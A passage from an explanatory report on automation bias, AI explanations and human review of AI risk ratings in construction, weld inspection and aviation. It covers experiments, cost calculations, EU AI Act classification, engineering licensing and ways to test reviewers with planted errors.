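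Showing the separate assessments did most of its harm when they agreed. The rate at which people rejected wrong advice then fell from 37.5% to 25%, although Mishra and colleagues had designed the experiment so that agreement did not predict accuracy. When the assessments disagreed, showing the disagreement made no difference to people's decisions. Both car assessments came from the same AI model, so they could share a mistake. VIPER's three models use the same sensors, so their agreement could give an engineer similar false comfort.

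Interpretable models can have this problem too. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model instead of the case. Con Edison's engineers, however, used their interpretable model to find errors in its data, and Fok and Weld accept that explanations can be useful for that.

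### Explanations that make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the maze example. Across five experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually set to be right 80% of the time. Its wrong paths always crossed a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following the highlighted path was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation, although they described the same path. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

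In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Together they probably saw only about 45 wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several percent. A program that can colour its own mistake blue could also have corrected it, but it is often useful for a planning tool to show the conflict instead. On the slab flag, the tool could mark that the last recorded inspection predates the pour, but only the engineer can find out why.

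The experiment closest to engineering inspection took place at a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had workers inspect 200 product images each, for a total of 9,600 inspections. All the workers saw an AI quality score and a picture of a faultless product. In one of the two conditions, workers also saw a heatmap marking where the AI located a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar test with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays.

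| Study and participants | What the fuller display added | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, online volunteers | Separate assessments and explanations | 67.8% → 77.4% | 43.8% → 35.4% |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | Heatmap | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Heatmap | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

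Only the factory workers improved on both measures, and they took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap. A likely reason for the difference is that a worker could compare the marked spot with the faultless product and see whether a part was missing. A heatmap on an X-ray also marks a spot, but it is still hard to judge whether the shadow there is a lesion. This supports the verifiability argument, though Senoner and colleagues did not test that explanation.

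The underlying evidence may affect people differently from an explanation of the AI. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence. Still, they are a reason to put the pour record one click away from the driver.

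### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

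When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time. In the groups with a delay or an extra step, that rate fell to 48%, and correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the delay or extra step recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Participants answered 57% of all questions correctly with the extra step and 56% without it. Since the step helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from the averages. Answering first was not clearly better than waiting or clicking.

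On a site, engineers could list the day's most worrying activities before opening the planning tool. Comparing their list with the tool's would then show any activity that worried them but had a low rating. The meal experiment makes this worth trying, but it didn't test cases where the screen leaves out advice.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference.

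Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 units; when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust advice. If so, engineers who know their site may benefit more from an AI tool than a reviewer who sees only its screen.

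The same researchers updated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) included 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same overall pattern. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and the comparison doesn't separate the two errors. If an AI is better than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow the AI will also produce a gain.

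### From volunteers to engineers

Many of these experiments used online volunteers who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found less automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The four studies in its review that found no automation bias all used experts doing such tasks. Volunteers paid by the task may hurry, while an engineer responsible for the decision has a reason to check the advice more carefully.

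Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice, however. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions, but their accuracy fell too.

Training may also make people less likely to accept wrong advice without making them more likely to reject right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was about 8% for cadets and 18%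 for the public. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of all the trials counted. The researchers can't say how much of the cadets' advantage came from training, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises research on pilots and people who monitor equipment using older automated systems. These users acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that the automation had failed to flag. The second mistake corresponds to a wrong "low" rating on a planning tool. Most of the experiments above could not measure it because participants received advice on every case.

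The direction of the results probably applies to engineers better than the percentages do. An engineer can walk to the props or telephone the crane supervisor, while most volunteers had only the screen. But walking to the props takes far longer than tracing a maze, so engineers may be more tempted to skip the check.

A trial with engineers should include wrong "low" ratings as well as wrong "high" ones. It would need about 170 decisions on wrong ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 50% to 35%. If each engineer judged four wrong ratings, each group would need just over 40 engineers, plus some extra because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. This would be a much larger study than VIPER's usability studies, but a large contractor could manage it.

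### What an hour of checking is worth

Suppose a driver is wrong 5% of the time, and acting on a wrong one sends a crew of 25 home for an eight-hour shift, which costs 200 hours. A check takes one hour and always catches the error. On average, checking saves

0.05 × 200 − 1 = 9 hours

The check saves more time than it takes if the driver is wrong more than 0.5% of the time. Even if it caught only 60% of the errors, it would save five hours.

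This is the value of checking, and only part of it comes from the driver. If an engineer who saw only "high" needed three hours to reassess the work and caught the same errors, that would save 10 − 3 = 7 hours, so the driver would add two. If checking the driver also took three hours, the driver would add nothing, which illustrates the verifiability argument.

The calculation so far covers only one of the two errors. A check can also wrongly clear a driver that is true. Let *m* be the chance of this, and suppose that dismissing a true driver costs 10,000 hours on average, counting the small chance of a serious accident. The saving becomes

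0.05 × 200 − 1 − 0.95 × m × 10,000

If *m* is one in 1,000, the last term is 9.5 hours, which cancels the entire benefit. A quick check may therefore be enough to decide where to look next, but not to dismiss the flag. An engineer should also check the pour record before dismissing "concrete 20 hours old" because a foreman remembers pouring on Monday.

The sums also hold only if the person who does the check cares equally about every hour. The engineer spends the one hour, but somebody else may lose the 200. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh their own effort against their own reward, and their experiment with larger payments supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A tool that lets engineers accept a rating with one click but requires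 a written reason for every override would discourage corrections in the same way.

### Deadlines and false alarms

A deadline changes which checks are worth doing first. Suppose an engineer has one hour left and two possible checks. One takes the full hour and saves an expected 10 hours of needless delay. The other takes five minutes and saves an expected four hours, because its driver is wrong 2% of the time. The short check saves 48 hours per hour of effort, so the engineer should do it first, even though the long one saves more in total. If there is no time to check a driver, postponing the work is the better default, because with the figures above, obeying an unchecked flag wastes 10 hours on average, while dismissing it loses 9,500 hours.

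People may behave differently under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. Pressure could make an engineer accept the rating to save time, or dismiss it to keep the job moving. On a building site, dismissing a "high" rating seems more likely, because accepting it stops the work.

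False alarms have a similar effect. Suppose 90 of a tool's 100 flags each month are false. By the first formula, checking each flag saves 179 hours on average, so checks have become far more valuable. But an engineer who dismisses every flag without checking will be right 90 times. Even if one in 50 of the dismissed true flags leads to an accident, the month has an 82% chance of passing without one. Experience then makes dismissing flags seem safe, much as the earlier lifts at Willow Island made day-old concrete seem strong enough.

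Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This may do little harm when a tool rates a risk "high", since a "high" that is almost always right hardly needs checking, but it could mean that nobody is checking on the rare occasion when the tool wrongly rates a risk "low".

None of the main experiments on explanations tested a tool whose warnings were mostly false, so it is unclear whether stated reasons would keep engineers checking warnings after weeks of false alarms, or whether engineers would stop reading the reasons too. A site could find out by recording how often engineers open the evidence behind a flag, and whether this falls as false alarms accumulate.

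### Which slab drivers are cheap to check

An engineer can check every fact in the slab flag faster than they could do a full reassessment. But checking a fact and assessing the hazard behind it can take very different amounts of work.

| Driver | Quick check | What the quick check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete 20 hours old at loading, in cold weather | Read the pour record and the slab's temperature log | Whether the concrete is strong enough for the pallets |
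| Last inspection of the temporary supports: nine days ago | Ask for the inspection sheets | If there are none, the condition of the props |
| Crane lifts above a crew during the loading | Call the lift supervisor and compare the crane's route with the crew's position | Whether everyone will keep to the plan |

The crane line is the most like a path through a maze. A drawing of the crane's route and the crew's work area would quickly show the engineer the conflict between them, and would nearly settle whether there is a dropped-load hazard without a structural calculation.

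The line about the inspection is easy to disprove, but confirming it can take a lot of work. Without a signed sheet, the engineer has to inspect the props, which is part of the full assessment. The tool should show who was responsible for the inspection so that the engineer knows whom to call.

The concrete line is the most likely to mislead, though it looks the easiest to check. Confirming the concrete's age takes two minutes, but this driver saves very little of the structural work unless the tool also shows the estimated and required strengths, as the imagined flag for Willow Island did.

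With two hours left, the engineer should make the two calls first, then spend the remaining time on the concrete's strength and, if no inspection sheet turns up, on the props.

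## Who answers for the decision: law, licensing and safety cases

An engineer who overrides a rating may have to defend that decision to an employer, a licensing board or a court. The law on what the tool must show the engineer beforehand is patchy, and its requirements depend more on the kind of task the tool performs than on how dangerous the work is.

### One purchase, five legal positions

Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, imagines a contractor who is repairing a highway bridge and buys a single AI platform from a single supplier. The contractor uses five of its agents, language models that can read project files and write to some of them. Samsami works out where each agent stands under American rules and under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. (This legal label has nothing to do with a "high"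 rating on a flag.)

| Agent | Task | Legal position, according to Samsami |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Checks documents against the specification | Transparency duties only |
| Workforce | Assigns crews and scores subcontractors | High-risk under the AI Act, with no exemption |
| Site safety | Looks for missing protective equipment and tired machine operators | High-risk, and the fatigue module may be illegal |
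| Inspection | Rates the condition of the structure | Not high-risk; US bridge inspection rules and licensing law limit its use |
| Forecasting | Predicts schedule and cost | No duties in any law reviewed |

The positions differ because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Its high-risk list includes systems that assign tasks to people based on their behaviour, but not systems that rate the risk from a cracked girder. Some listed systems can be exempt if they hardly influence the decision, but not if they profile individuals.

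Samsami concludes that a contractor who classified the platform only once would get four-fifths of it wrong. That figure is slightly too high, because two of the five agents are high-risk, and labelling them all high-risk would be wrong for only three. A real bridge also wouldn't have all five positions at once, since US inspection rules don't govern a bridge in Portugal. But Samsami's advice to classify each function separately, with a date and a named owner, is sound.

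Someone also needs to be responsible for the connections between agents. If the forecasting agent plans repairs around a wrong condition rating from the inspection agent, neither of the people responsible for the two agents is in a position to see the mistake, even if both are competent.

### Whether the AI Act reaches a bridge

The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Samsami points out that bridges, tunnels and buildings are not on the list, so the law does not cover the agent a civil engineer would consider most safety-critical.

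This is right about the inspection agent, but a bridge can still come under the Act as part of a road. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk because it helps to prevent a collapse. They treat predictive maintenance as outside the category, so a model that forecasts a bridge's condition is not high-risk.

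Even the camera qualifies only if its intended user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has designated as a critical entity. A contractor's planning tool for an ordinary building site would not qualify. A European version of VIPER very probably would not either, because the draft excludes nuclear energy production, except for a plant's electrical components.

The Commission leaves out predictive maintenance on the grounds that it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can operate safely without it. This is convincing if inspectors visit every bridge on a fixed schedule whatever the tool predicts, but much less so if the tool also sets the schedule, because a wrong "low" rating then delays the inspection that might have exposed the error.

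A 2026 amendment makes the law's wording more favourable to this objection. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, which defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure endangers people or property. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that for AI in products such a failure can include a false negative. A lawyer could argue that missing a crack also counts as such a failure, but the Commission's example supports the opposite reading.

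The vendor's description of the tool also matters. The recitals to the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that a safety function depends on the provider's intended purpose. According to ADVANT Nctm, a general disclaimer of high-risk uses isn't enough if the vendor's own examples promote them.

Samsami considers the law on fatigue detection unresolved. Since February 2025, the Act has banned inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, excludes purely physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. A camera that detects when a crane driver is drowsy is therefore probably legal, though it may still be high-risk because it monitors an individual.

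The choice of drivers can change a tool's legal position in the same way. The slab flag's three drivers describe concrete, props and a crane. If the vendor added a fourth, "this crane operator has had two near misses", the tool would be evaluating a person's performance, and the high-risk duties could apply to it.

### What the Act requires where it applies

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

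Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

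Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a list of drivers or sets a test of whether such a list is faithful or complete. A tool that showed only a "high" rating might comply if its instructions were good enough.

Another article gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them, but it excludes the infrastructure category. A carpenter who lost work because of the workforce agent might therefore be entitled to an explanation, but the article would not entitle a driver on the bridge to know why the road authority kept it open.

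The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before those dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A contractor could therefore use a crew-allocation tool bought in 2026 for years without these protections.

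Technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Until the others appear, vendors have little official guidance on how much explanation is enough.

### Responsible charge

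American rules for civil engineers regulate the person, not the software. Samsami reports that the National Bridge Inspection Standards require at least one qualified team leader to be at the bridge and actively take part throughout the inspection. The standards do not mention AI, automation or drones, so they do not prohibit an inspection agent, but the agent cannot replace the team leader. Having qualified people on site does not guarantee that defects are found, since qualified inspectors visited the Memphis bridge every year and missed the crack.

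State licensing law adds the doctrine of *responsible charge*. Samsami cites a model law, a template for state legislation, that defines this as full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. An engineer who signs off a result they cannot explain could break licensing rules even though no law on AI applies.

A licensing board might ask the slab engineer a year later why the loading went ahead on Thursday. The drivers would help with part of the answer because they show which hazards the engineer knew about at six o'clock. A note beside each one ("inspection sheets found, props checked Wednesday 17:30") would record what the engineer did about it. The firm would need to have saved the drivers, notes and input data that morning.

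The board would then ask how the engineer knew that the slab could carry the pallets, and none of the drivers covers that. It might also ask about the ground under the timber pads. "It wasn't on the list" would be a poor defence, because responsible charge covers all of the work, including anything the tool had no information about.

Reasons written by a language model are riskier to repeat to a board because they may not be the real reasons for the tool's rating. The engineer should therefore testify only to facts he or she has checked.

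Drivers can also hurt an engineer's defence, since a stated warning is evidence that the engineer knew about the hazard. Some firms might therefore prefer a tool that explains less. That would be a bad reason to hide a hazard from the person who has to deal with it, and the "high" rating would still be on record without its drivers.

### Aviation: explaining the assumptions

Aviation is closer to having its own rules on explanation. The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft to aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not yet binding. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

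In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

This goes well beyond a list of drivers, which explains only an output. To meet the same standard, the slab tool would have to state that it takes air temperature from a district forecast (an assumption) and has no data about the ground (a limitation). These statements would probably help the engineer more than a precise attribution for each driver. They would also be easy to provide, because the developer knows both facts before the tool rates anything.

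Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it would classify AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. On a building site, this would separate a tool that displays a "low" rating from one that automatically releases the work on that rating. The two might use the same model, but the second would need much stronger evidence because no engineer has to agree before work starts.

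### The safety case for a weld-reading model

A regulator can require the operator to make a *safety case* instead of prescribing what the screen must show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The usual standard in Britain is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*). In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) define this as reducing risk until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefits, and apply it to a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds.

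The network sorts each image into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles) or lack of penetration (missing weld metal). It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether using the network is a good idea, because calling a cracked weld sound costs far more than repairing a sound one. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore calculate *model risk*, the expected cost of acting on the model's output:

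R(s) = Σ P(o | s) × C(o, s)

Here s is the weld's true state, o is the model's output, P(o | s) is the probability of o given s, and C(o, s) is the cost of acting on o when the true state is s.

Take a cracked weld. The test set had 64 of them, and the network recognised 62 and called two sound. Di Francesco and colleagues in effect add one to the count for each of the four possible outputs, so that an error that never occurred in the test still has some probability. The chance of a missed crack is then 3/68, or 4.4%. Their assumptions put the average cost of a missed crack at £48,750, which contributes about £2,150. Repairing the cracks that the network recognises contributes £926, and repairs for the wrong defect add about £81. The total is close to the £3,156 in their results:

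| True state of the weld | Inspector reads every image | Network alone | Network, with an inspector checking some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The lack-of-penetration result is surprising because the network recognised all 60 of those welds. Allowing a 1/64 probability for an error that had not yet occurred adds about £1,520 per weld, enough to make the inspector the cheaper choice. More testing could reverse this result. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that, for 100 such images, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. They recommend testing where the results could change the decision, which isn't always where the uncertainty is greatest.

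In the mixed approach, the inspector sees only the images that the network classifies as cracking or lack of penetration. This saves money on sound welds because the inspector catches false alarms and cancels unnecessary repairs. But it makes cracked welds more expensive, because the project pays for the inspector's time and still misses the most dangerous error, cracked welds that the network classifies as sound.

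Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, 100 of them cracked. At the study's prices, having an inspector read every image costs £450,000. The mixed approach costs about £384,000, including the expected cost of failures, but leaves about four cracked welds unrepaired. Having the inspector instead check every image that the network classified as sound would catch those four, but the total cost would be about £474,000, which is more than having the inspector read every image.

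The mixed approach has the lowest expected cost in this example, but it is doubtful that it is ALARP. British courts and regulators normally expect a company to keep reducing risk until the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. Having an inspector read every image costs about £282,000 more in inspection and repairs than the mixed approach, and prevents expected failures worth about £215,000. The extra cost is only 1.3 times the benefit, so the legal test would probably require the inspector to read every image.

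The calculation also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic but chose it because it sets the hardest benchmark for the network to beat. The network would look better against realistic inspectors, and the method can include an inspector's error rate if somebody measures it.

Explanations play only a small part in this safety case. For one image that the network had correctly classified as lack of penetration, the researchers calculated which pixels most affected the result, and which changes would make the network classify the weld as sound. Both methods highlighted the dark line where metal was missing. This is some evidence that the network relies on the defect rather than, say, a label on the film. But the image is only one example, from a class in which the network made no errors, and none of the costs in the table depend on these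 explanations. Explanations of the two missed cracks would have been more useful, because they might have shown what kind of crack the network fails to detect.

A safety case can also be well argued even though the person who signs it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely as deadlines shorten and AI writes more of the documents. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone. The slab engineer, for example, could be asked to predict the rating for a different pour time, which would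 test an ability that an engineer in responsible charge is assumed to have.

### Human review as legitimacy without control

European and American rules both rely on a person to review the output. Samsami, drawing on work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, argues that such review often makes a system look legitimate without controlling it, because the reviewer lacks the information, the time or the standing to disagree. The reviewer still gets the blame when something goes wrong. Experiments on automation bias support the concern.

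This criticism shows that the claim "an engineer reviews every flag" is not evidence of control until somebody has measured what the review achieves. It doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be better. In the weld study, the inspector more than halved the cost of false alarms on sound welds.

Samsami's remedy is to state review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of output. If a tool raises 60 flags a day and each takes 10 minutes to check, checking them all takes 10 hours. An engineer with four hours to spare can check 24 flags properly or give each of the 60 four minutes. The first option would leave 180 flags unchecked after a five-day week, by which time much of the work would already have gone ahead.

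A site can also have enough reviewer time over the whole day but too little at the busiest time. If 40 of the 60 flags concern work that starts at eight, and the reviews begin at six, the site needs four reviewers for those two hours. The daily total should also include time for checking some low ratings. A sample of 12 a day at 10 minutes each would add two hours.

A firm that can't staff the review has to reduce the number of flags, make each check faster or delay the work. Raising the threshold for a flag is easiest, but it only moves activities into the low ratings that nobody opens. Better drivers can make checks faster. If a link to the pour record cut the average check from 10 minutes to six, the 60 flags would take six hours instead of 10.

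Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it well. A firm can test this by planting errors, as airport security services do when they insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. For the slab, the tester could make the screen show "concrete 72 hours old" and a "low" rating while the linked pour record still shows 20 hours. Reviewers will catch the error only if they open the record. The software must hold the real work until it has revealed the planted error and restored the correct rating.

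The test needs many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 could still be missing up to one in seven errors, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the true miss rate is below 5% takes 59 planted errors without a miss, or about 12 weeks at one per working day. The firm could get an answer sooner by pooling several reviewers' results, but the average might hide one reviewer who approves everything.

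Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake the tester thought of. A false date shows whether reviewers open the records, but not whether they would notice thawing ground that no record mentions. Records from before past accidents and near misses are better for testing this, because investigators have already established what those records left out. The tester can show reviewers these records and ask what they would check before allowing the work to start.

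Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. At Willow Island, the testing laboratory apparently had no contractual power to stop the job, so it could not have delayed the next lift even if it had been able to catch every planted error in a test. A firm can check whether its reviewers have this authority by recording how often their objections delayed work and who overruled them when work continued.
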